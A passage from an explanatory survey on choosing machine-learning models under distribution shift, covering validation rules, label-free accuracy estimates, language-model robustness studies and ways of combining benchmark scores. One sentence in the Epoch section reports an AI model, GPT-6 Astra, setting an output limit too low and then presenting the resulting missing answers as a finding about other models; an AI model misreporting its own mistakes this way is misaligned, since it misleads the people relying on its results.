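Several papers from 2026 follow these rules. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) states that it uses training-domain validation. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which studies synthetic shifts, uses fixed selection rules that draw on no shifted data and reports the oracle only as a reference. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, and used training-domain validation to select models for all nine methods. These careful papers are too few to show what most researchers do. The main comparisons by Dong and colleagues also test each model on only one domain, so a search range tuned to that domain could go unnoticed.

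Readers should check what a paper means by "oracle". Dong and colleagues use it for a model trained on the target domain, and they label that model invalid for comparison. It sets a much higher upper limit than choosing among models trained on other domains. In diagnosing motor faults, their oracle scored 99.9% and the best other method scored 78.2%.

They conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal gains over plain training. Their own results look somewhat better than that for one method, MOOSA, which trains the network on extra puzzles such as predicting one signal from another. MOOSA had higher mean accuracy than plain training in all ten comparisons that used several training domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Plain training may therefore be easier to beat on combined signals than on the images in DomainBed.

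### Attempts at a better rule

A developer could try to combine the two usable rules. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed such a rule on two image datasets, fixed it, and then tested it on two others. The rule works as follows:

1. Score 64 hyperparameter settings by training-domain validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of those, leave out every training domain in turn and measure accuracy on it.
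3. Choose the setting with the highest mean accuracy minus the standard deviation between domains, which favours settings that work evenly.

Across 14 test domains, the rule beat ordinary validation in five and lost in nine. With each dataset weighted equally, its average advantage was 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). Results for single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera-trap location to a loss of 4.3 points in one model of car. In an earlier experiment, favoring a high minimum score across the left-out domains was no more successful, although it needed three times as many training runs per setting.

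The rule for choosing a model should be fixed before the final test. Otherwise, its designer could keep whichever version happened to do best on the test sets. The rule's apparent success could then be due to the test data, even if the rule uses none of them when choosing a model.

Validation data from the training domains may be more useful for choosing between models with nearly equal accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues keep every checkpoint within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then choose among them by the quality of the predicted probabilities. On 360 training runs, this slightly improved the probabilities on the new domains. Accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The accuracy filter is essential, because when they chose by calibration error alone on Office-Home, they picked the untrained network in about 95% of runs. An untrained network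 can be well calibrated if it guesses with suitably low confidence.

### Worst-class accuracy when groups are unknown

A developer who expects the mix of groups to change may want the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, but measuring that requires validation data labelled by group, such as sex or hospital. In their study of more than 10,000 models, Yang and colleagues tested a substitute that needs only class labels. They computed accuracy for each class and stopped training at the point where the worst class's accuracy was highest. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy this loses compared with an oracle that picks the best stopping point.

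| Validation score to maximize | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Hair colour in portraits (CelebA) | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Overall accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a model when one class is rare. If 90% of patients are healthy, a model that labels everyone healthy is right 90% of the time, but its worst-class accuracy is zero. On these datasets, the group with the lowest accuracy often belongs to the rarer class, so choosing a model by its worst-class accuracy also helps that group.

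The substitute can still miss poor accuracy on a small group within a class. Suppose 95% of the blond people in a dataset are women and 5% are men, and a model is right on 90% of the women and 20% of the men. Its accuracy on the blond class is 86.5%, which doesn't reveal the low accuracy on men. The rule also doesn't protect against a change in the link between groups and labels. Tan and colleagues found that even true worst-group accuracy on ID data was an unreliable guide after such a change.

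### Agreement between models on unlabelled data

Often a developer has plenty of data from the new setting but no labels for them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use such data when there are several models to compare. The agreement of two models is the share of examples to which they give the same label, whether or not that label is right. Among neural networks, when ID and OOD accuracy follow a straight line on probit axes, ID and OOD agreement do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. This leads to a simple procedure:

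1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the accuracies probably don't follow a line either, and the estimates will be poor.
5. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy from the same line:

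$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h) = \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(h)) + b\big).$$

On the satellite images in FMoW, for example, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a model with 60% ID accuracy, it gives an estimate of 54.8%. The line fitted to the true accuracies, which requires labels, gives 53.1%.

This version cannot change the ranking of the models, because if the slope is positive, the model with the highest ID accuracy always gets the highest estimate. The procedure is useful because it indicates how far accuracy will fall and whether the ID ranking is likely to hold.

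A second version, ALine-D, can change the ranking because it also uses each pair's own agreement on the new data. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, then for models $h$ and $h'$

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h) + p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h')}{2} = q_{\mathrm{OOD}} + a\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{ID}}(h) + p_{\mathrm{ID}}(h')}{2} - q_{\mathrm{ID}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probit of a model's accuracy and $q$ the probit of the pair's agreement. Everything on the right is known. Each pair supplies one equation, and with at least three models a least-squares fit gives an estimate for every one of them. A model that agrees with the others less than the line predicts gets a lower estimate. The last column below gives the average error of ALine-D in percentage points.

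| Shifted data | R-squared, accuracy | R-squared, agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

Using the check in step 4, a developer would have noticed the problems with the camera traps and the tissue slides, but not the one with CIFAR-10.2. On CIFAR-10.2, both fits are nearly perfect but the lines have different slopes (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement), so the estimates are about four points off.

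The method applies only to neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line did not match the accuracy line for other models, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A developer with only one network can use checkpoints from its training run as the set of models. This gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

The match between the lines is an observation with no general proof, and an exception is easy to imagine. If all the models have learned to recognize cows by the grass, they will agree that a camel on grass is a cow.

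### How well label-free estimates rank models

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting OOD performance without labels on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, measuring the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table shows three of the four methods that did best overall. Thresholded confidence measures the share of new examples on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold learned from ID data. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered.

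| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement on the line | Methods above 0.7, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camera traps of Beery and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0 |
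| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, blond men only | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, ill women only | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods do best on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies mostly used to test them. On the tissue slides and the X-rays, choosing the model with the highest agreement estimate would tend to be worse than choosing at random. The results for each group come from only 30 models, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the failures occur in most of the ten methods.

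Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence will count the mistake as a correct prediction. To test this, they evaluated five of the methods on single classes of another dataset, PACS. These classes also form subgroups but lack a strong spurious cue. Average correlations there were between 0.64 and 0.79.

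The high correlations also need to be compared with those from ranking the models by ordinary ID accuracy, which is not among the benchmark's ten methods. On ImageNetV2, ID accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly, so a label-free method can hardly improve on it. Label-free methods would be most valuable where ID accuracy ranks models poorly, as on Camelyon17, but most of them also rank models poorly there.

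Newer estimators have not settled the matter. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's raw output scores, before they are converted to probabilities, and learns from labelled ID data which combinations of scores tend to go with correct answers. On two sets of Amazon reviews with a changed mix of groups, the main version's average error was about 1 point, compared with nearly 6 for thresholded confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, thresholded confidence did better, with an error of 2.3 points compared with 4.2 for ALSA. These are errors in estimating one model's overall accuracy, so they do not show how well the method would rank models or detect a failing group. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods are unreliable because they use evidence only from the model being evaluated, and it adds evidence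 from a large pretrained model. That could expose errors that similarly trained models share, provided the pretrained model does not make the same ones.

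## What do these questions look like for language models?

In the image studies, researchers could usually build an in-distribution (ID) test set because they knew what a model had trained on. This is seldom possible with language models, because developers often don't disclose the vast collections of text they train on or the examples of prompts and good responses they use for fine-tuning. An outsider can't tell whether a benchmark resembles the training data, differs from it, or was included in it. A benchmark score is therefore not an ID score in the earlier sense, and effective robustness has no clear baseline, which was also true for OpenAI's original CLIP models.

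Language models are also harder to score than image classifiers. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but two replies to a customer can both be acceptable and still differ in quality. A score of 73% can mean different things, because some researchers ask another model which of two replies is better, some count how often a model repeats its answer, and some grade work by hand against a list of requirements.

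Without a known training set, researchers measure change from something they do know, such as the prompts used in fine-tuning, the original wording of a question or a set of benchmarks. What changes also varies a great deal between studies. Suppose that a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions:

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Customers in another country start sending questions of their own | May differ, because the questions differ |
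| Rewording | "How do I close my account?" becomes "What must I do to close an account?" | Stays the same |
| Change of task | The bank asks the model to write its quarterly report | Is a different kind of output |

When researchers reword test questions, they create a synthetic shift under Taori and colleagues' definition. A model that handles the reworded questions may still fail when it serves new customers. Even if it serves them well, that is little evidence that it can write a report.

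### New users, places and months

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied natural shifts in real prompts. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They kept the first prompt and response from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

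- By time, into 12 equal parts in order of date, which they call months. A model trains on earlier months and then meets prompts from a later one.
- By user group, into eight groups that differ in how early the users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
- By place, using nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 192 combinations of an original source and a target source. For each one, they did the following:

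1. Fine-tune a base model on prompts and responses from the original source.
2. Fine-tune a second copy of the same base model on an equal amount of data from the target source.
3. Have both copies answer 100 prompts from the target source that were not in the second copy's training data.
4. Ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which of the two answers is better.

Both copies start from the same pretrained model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the fine-tuning data even if nobody outside the developer knows what data the base model was trained on. Seegmiller and Preum used three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 27 original training sets to make 81 fine-tuned models. The table compares the performance of models trained on the original source with that of models trained on the target source, averaged over the three base models. The published shares add up to slightly less than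 100%. MAUVE measures how similar the two sets of prompts are, and was 0.96 for random samples of the whole collection.

| What changed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

On average, the models lost 73% of the comparisons. This figure measures how often a model's answers were worse, not how far its accuracy fell. A model whose answers are slightly worse on 88 out of 100 prompts loses 88% of the comparisons, even if every answer would have satisfied a user. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that had a winner. The models trained on earlier months lost 54% of such comparisons, so the effect of time was small by that standard, although losses tended to grow as the gap in time widened.

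The size of the shift does not explain the difference between the rows. Prompts differed less between user groups than between months, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. One likely reason is that in the time comparison, the second copy trains on all months up to and including the target month. If the target is month 7 and the first copy trained on months 0 to 3, about half of the second copy's data come from those four months.

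Another possible reason is that the second copy had an unusually large advantage in the user-group and place comparisons, because it may have trained on prompts from the same people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts and kept the test prompts out of its training data, but they also noticed that heavy users often sent many variations of one template. A model trained on some of those variations is well prepared for the rest, but might do less well on prompts from new members of the same group.

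The loss rates for place also varied little, with a standard deviation of about five points across the 72 combinations. Some combinations pair Paris with Tokyo and others pair New York with Pennsylvania, so the rates would probably vary more if distance between the prompts were the main cause. Comparing two models that were both trained on the target source, but on different users, would help show how much of the loss comes from the shift itself.

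Like Calderon and colleagues' target drop, the loss rate is a poor guide to choosing a model. Between user groups, Llama3-8B lost 85% of its comparisons and Qwen2.5-14B lost 89%, but each comparison was against another copy of the same model. Qwen could therefore have the higher loss rate and still answer every prompt better than Llama.

The results are more useful to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' prompts and then expands. They suggest that the company should collect prompts from its new customers too, and that doubling the size of the base model won't remove the need. Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of representative prompts and found that later prompts tended to be longer and give explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual. A test set built from a product's first few months could therefore miss much of what users later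 ask for.

It is much less clear what LENS implies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which learn from far more varied data than 10,000 prompts from one group of users. LENS also covers only English. Seegmiller and Preum cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which language models' reading comprehension fell, by 70% in the worst case, as passages drifted from the versions in the pretraining data.

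### The same question in other words

Many studies of robustness in language models reword a question and check whether the answer changes. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this kind of robustness mostly follows from being good at the task, so it needs less separate attention from researchers. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of each question. The versions differed in wording, the worked examples in the prompt, random characters added to the prompt, and temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

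Their main measure, output consistency, is the share of questions on which all 24 answers agree. If $m(x_i^v)$ is the model's answer to version $v$ of question $i$, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[m(x_i^{v}) \equiv m(x_i^{v'}) \text{ for all versions } v, v'\big].$$

Across the models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of performance went with 1.05 extra points of consistency. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the models scored 95% to 97% and their consistency was between 81% and 94%. High accuracy alone would not make them this consistent. If a model with 96% accuracy made its errors independently in each of the 24 versions of the prompt, it would be right on all 24 only 38% of the time. Most of the models' errors must therefore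 fall on the same few reviews, however the prompt presents them.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables, where performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 across datasets. They conclude that very high performance on a task is a sign that a model is ready to be used for it.

This doesn't contradict LENS, because a model fine-tuned on prompts from California could answer each question from Tokyo the same way in all 24 versions and still do worse than a model fine-tuned on prompts from Tokyo. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to changes that preserve the meaning, and say that it may not hold for stronger attacks or models that use tools. They left out closed models because of the cost, so the evidence doesn't cover many of the products that companies choose between.

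A user usually compares models on one task, but the six datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science questions, so differences between tasks may account for a large part of the 92.4% of variance explained. Including very weak models similarly inflated R-squared for image models. Even with only 7.6% of the variance unexplained, if consistency had a standard deviation of 30 points across all the results, predictions of it would typically be off by about eight points.

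In the study, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but the larger model's consistency was 78% and the smaller's was 56%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference in consistency is about 6.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same models were six points apart in performance and 40 points apart in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe such differences between models as comparatively weak, which is a fair summary of all their data. But a user who picked the smaller model because the two had almost tied on BoolQ would get far less consistent answers.

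Consistency also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy.

### Does the wording change the ranking?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no type of change was consistently the hardest. Replacing spaces with tabs, for example, had only a minor effect on performance. They treat the different versions as interchangeable sources of noise. They cite Lunardi and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing often lowers models' scores but leaves their ranking stable. Recht and colleagues also found lower scores and a largely stable ranking when they retested ImageNet models.

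Noise of this sort can still reverse the order of two close candidates. Suppose that model A scores two points higher than model B on average over all reasonable prompt formats, and that each format shifts each model's score independently, with a standard deviation of two points. A developer who tests with a single format will see B ahead 24% of the time. Averaging over four formats reduces this to 8%, and averaging over 24 reduces it to below 0.1%. In practice, some formats may suit one model more than the other, and a developer who always uses the same format would do better to test with that format.

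### Easy questions, answered right every time

Consistency matters more when nobody checks the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests it on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. The test goes beyond rewording, since a picture with different objects can have a different answer. Researchers designed the variants, so the shift isn't natural.

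The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time.

The stricter score separates the models better. The five models were within about two points of one another on a single try, but their consistent scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. With 136 families, each consistent score is uncertain by roughly four to seven points either way, so the gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but models next to each other in the ranking may be tied.

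These figures are similar to those for IMDB, where performance was 95% to 97% and consistency was 81% to 94%, but the two groups of researchers draw nearly opposite conclusions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues find consistency impressively high because they compare it with what independent errors would produce, while Kelly and colleagues find it too low because they compare it with the perfect score expected on elementary tasks. The disagreement is mostly about what a user needs. A model that fails on one family in seven may be good enough for someone who reads each answer before acting on it, but an automated process that repeats the same simple step thousands of times would run into those failures constantly.

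Humanity's First Exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues admitted an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This resembles the selection behind ImageNet-A. The choice of those five models could also affect the ranking. Two were versions of Gemini, two of Claude and only one of GPT, so a question had more chances to qualify through a weakness of Gemini or Claude than through one of GPT. If newer models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this would give GPT-6.2 Astra a small advantage, but we can't tell from the published scores how large it might be.

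Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A user who works only with text should expect fewer failures than the overall score suggests. Even among visual tasks, the best model depends on the task. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was stronger overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colour, and Qwen-3.8-Max was worse than Seed-Evolving at counting. The choice of model made no difference on the 61.8% of counting questions that every model failed.

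### A different kind of work

People often choose a language model by its average score across many benchmarks, then use it for something none of those benchmarks covers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes one such average, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI has also given models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Staff grade the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague, and the score is the share of requirements met.

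In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the top scores, each meeting 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and they were also close on the index. In November, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tied on the index. Someone relying on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either model in either month, and would have missed the large difference in November.

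This is a change of task, so it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra copes badly with new users or unfamiliar wording. Most benchmark problems have answers that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A benchmark that only tests whether a model can write working code could easily miss this kind of mistake.

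The 17-point gap comes from a small number of tasks from a single organisation. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would be uncertain by about 17 points either way, so the lead would be barely distinguishable from zero. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for tracking what models can't yet do, but leaving out tasks that one model has mastered can make its average look worse in a comparison.

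How much the gap matters depends on how the user works. None of the six models in November met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, so neither of the leading models could take over the work unsupervised. In October, Hong and colleagues wrote that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. A user who plans to correct the output should have less to fix with a model that meets 82% of the requirements than with one that meets 65%, unless the requirements it misses are the ones that take the most work.

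The index can also hide differences between results on the benchmarks that go into it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that chose by the overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

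The newer models rank differently on GDPx, another collection of professional tasks, than on Epoch's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Both rankings could be right, because Epoch's tasks come from a research organisation and GDPx's come mostly from other professions. A research group might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2 and a chip designer GPT-6.2 Astra, though the chip designer should first check the chip design results, since the overall score also averages in ten other fields.

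## How can results on several shifts and metrics be combined into a choice?

Testing on several shifts gives each model a row of scores, and anyone who has to pick one model needs a rule for comparing the rows. In this invented example, three common rules lead to three different choices:

| | ID accuracy | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 80% | 76% | 55% |
| Model B | 90% | 88% | 84% | 60% |
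| Model C | 87% | 75% | 73% | 70% |

A has the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy. B has the highest mean over the shifts, at 77.3%, compared with 72.7% for C and 70.3% for A. C has the highest worst-case accuracy and never scores below 70%. Selecting on each measure gives a different model because each involves different assumptions about the data the model will be used on, and about whether a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another.

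| Rule | Choice | Assumption about use | Must scores on different tests be comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ID accuracy | A | New data resemble the training data, or the models keep their order | No |
| Highest mean over the shifts | B | Each shift makes up an equal share of use | Yes |
| Highest weighted mean | Depends on the weights | The user can estimate each shift's share | Yes |
| Highest worst score | C | Any one shift could make up all of the use | Yes |
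| Minimum level on every shift | Depends on the level | A model below the level is unusable | No, if each test has its own level |
| Best mean rank over the shifts | B | Only the order on each test matters | No |
| Keep every model that no other beats on all shifts | B and C | None, beyond use being some mix of the shifts | No |

### Weights, floors and shortlists

If a user can estimate how often each shift will occur, the weighted mean is the model's expected accuracy. Suppose that the third shift makes up a share $w$ of use and the first two split the rest equally. The expected accuracies, in percent, are then

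$$B:\ 86 - 26w, \qquad C:\ 74 - 4w.$$

C is ahead only when $w$ exceeds 12/22, or about 55%. The user therefore needs only a good reason to think that $w$ will be above or below 55%. No mix of the three shifts makes A better than B. If some of the later data resemble the training data and the rest are an equal mix of the three shifts, A is the best choice only when the data that resemble the training data make up more than 78% of the total.

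Weights can also reflect how much harm errors do. If an error on the third shift does three times as much harm as one elsewhere, C's errors do less harm in total once that shift exceeds 29% of use. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks built for such comparisons, which keep a separate score for each criterion and let users supply weights that add up to 1.

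Like worst-group accuracy, the worst score is a lower bound for any mix, which suits a user who has no idea what the mix will be. C's worst score is 70%, but on an equal mix C scores 4.7 points lower than B. Choosing by worst score also means that the choice can depend entirely on the hardest test. If the third test set consisted of photographs too blurred for anyone to label, every model would do worst there, and the other two tests would not affect the choice.

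One remedy is to measure each model's shortfall from the best model on each shift, and choose the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. Decision theorists call this minimax regret. The largest shortfalls are 15 points for A, 10 for B and 13 for C, so this rule selects B. But the choice depends on which other models are compared. Adding a model that scores 85% on the third shift and 50% on the other two would raise B's largest shortfall to 25 points and C's to only 15. The rule would then select C, even though the new model is a bad choice by the same rule.

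A minimum level makes sense when something outside the comparison determines what is acceptable. If the minimum is 65% on every shift, only C qualifies. At 60%, B and C both qualify, and B has the higher mean. At 75%, no model qualifies. Corso and colleagues declined to set minimum levels because the right level depends on the application. Aviation rules can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while doctors may accept far higher rates if the alternative is also risky. It is also hard to tell whether a model qualifies when its score is close to the minimum. If B's 60% comes from 500 images, it is uncertain by about four points either way, so B may fall short of a 60% minimum.

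The most cautious rule discards a model only if another is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto front. On the three shifts, this rule removes A and leaves B and C. If ID accuracy counts as a fourth test, A stays too, because its ID accuracy is two points higher than B's. The rule becomes nearly useless with many tests. If an independent coin toss decided which of two models did better on each test, one model would beat the other on all of three tests 25% of the time, but on all of ten tests only 0.2% of the time.

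### How other models can change the ranking

Averaging ranks avoids having to decide how much a point on each test should count, but it ignores the size of the gaps. Over the three shifts, A and C tie with a mean rank of 2.33, even though C is 15 points better than A on the third shift and only five and three points worse on the other two.

Mean ranks also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose someone adds four slightly weakened copies of C, each scoring a little below C on every shift but above 60% on the third. B drops from second to sixth place on the third shift, and its mean rank worsens from 1.33 to 2.67. C's mean rank stays at 2.33, so C now leads, although neither model's scores have changed. A developer could exploit this by submitting several weaker versions of a product.

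In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in results from HELM, a large suite of tests for language models. On world history questions, they ranked 15 models by accuracy, running time and output length, and averaged the ranks. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. The same thing can happen with newer models. It can also happen on leaderboards that use the mean win rate, because this gives the same order as the mean rank. A model's win rate on a test is the share of other models it beats, and the mean win rate averages this over the tests.

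Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain the problem with a theorem from the study of voting. They treat tests as voters and models as candidates. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no rule based only on the voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of votes.
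- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the final ranking.
- No single voter always determines the result.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two.

The mean rank fails the last condition. Comparing models in pairs and picking the one that wins on most tests meets it, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

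That count shows that circles are possible in most subjects, but not how common they are. In a broader experiment with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. However, four of their six measures were versions of accuracy, which hardly ever disagree with each other. With one accuracy measure plus time and length, the figure was 81%.

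They also describe conditions that rule out circles when the number of tests is odd. One is that the models can be lined up in a single order so that, on each test, one model does best and the others do worse the further they are from it in either direction. A, B and C meet this condition in alphabetical order. B wins by majority, and A comes second because it beats C on two of the three shifts.

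When majority comparisons give no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one model that beats every other. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine-learning tasks. Forty datasets had a consistent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and on 18 of the remaining 19 the procedure shortened the list of models.

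### How the scale of each test affects the mean

When models are ranked by mean score, tests with larger differences between models have more influence, whether or not they matter more to the user. Adding other models does not change the order of two models under this ranking. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Vote'n'Rank* that ranking by the mean may have created an illusion of progress. They propose a set of voting rules instead, which can also handle missing scores.

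Random label errors show how arbitrary this influence can be. Suppose two-thirds of the labels in the first two shifted test sets are replaced with random ones. Every model's score on those tests moves toward chance, and B's leads over C shrink from 13 and 11 points to about 4.3 and 3.7. The order of the models on each test stays the same, but C now has the highest mean because it leads B by 10 points on the third shift.

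Zhang and Hardt used changes of this kind to measure a benchmark's sensitivity, searching for the amounts of label noise in each task that would change the final ranking most. They also measured diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs between tasks, and found a correlation of 0.96 between sensitivity and diversity. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, noise could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs. On GLUE, whose language tasks are more alike, it could reverse 11%.

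These are worst cases, because the search could randomize 99% or more of a task's labels. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's labels intact, the OpenLLM figure fell to 13%. Adding noise to a task's labels affects the ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight, so the experiment effectively tests how much the weights matter.

For benchmarks based on win rates, Zhang and Hardt added lower-ranked models instead of noise. In more than half of the 11 benchmarks, this could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the list of leaders. Many of these lists had only about five models, so half the length was two places.

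Testing on several shifts is most informative when models respond to them differently, as the language models studied by Boglioni and colleagues did. If every shift put the models in the same order, one test would be enough to rank them. But the more the orders differ, the more the combined ranking depends on the weight given to each shift.

### A composite reliability score

Corso and colleagues combined five properties into a holistic reliability score in 2023. They applied it to more than 500 models for camera-trap photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

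| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| ID performance | Accuracy |
| Robustness to shifts | Accuracy on each of three shifts divided by ID accuracy, then averaged |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on adversarial examples divided by ID accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average calibration error divided by 0.5 |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Average success of four detection methods |

A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

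$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

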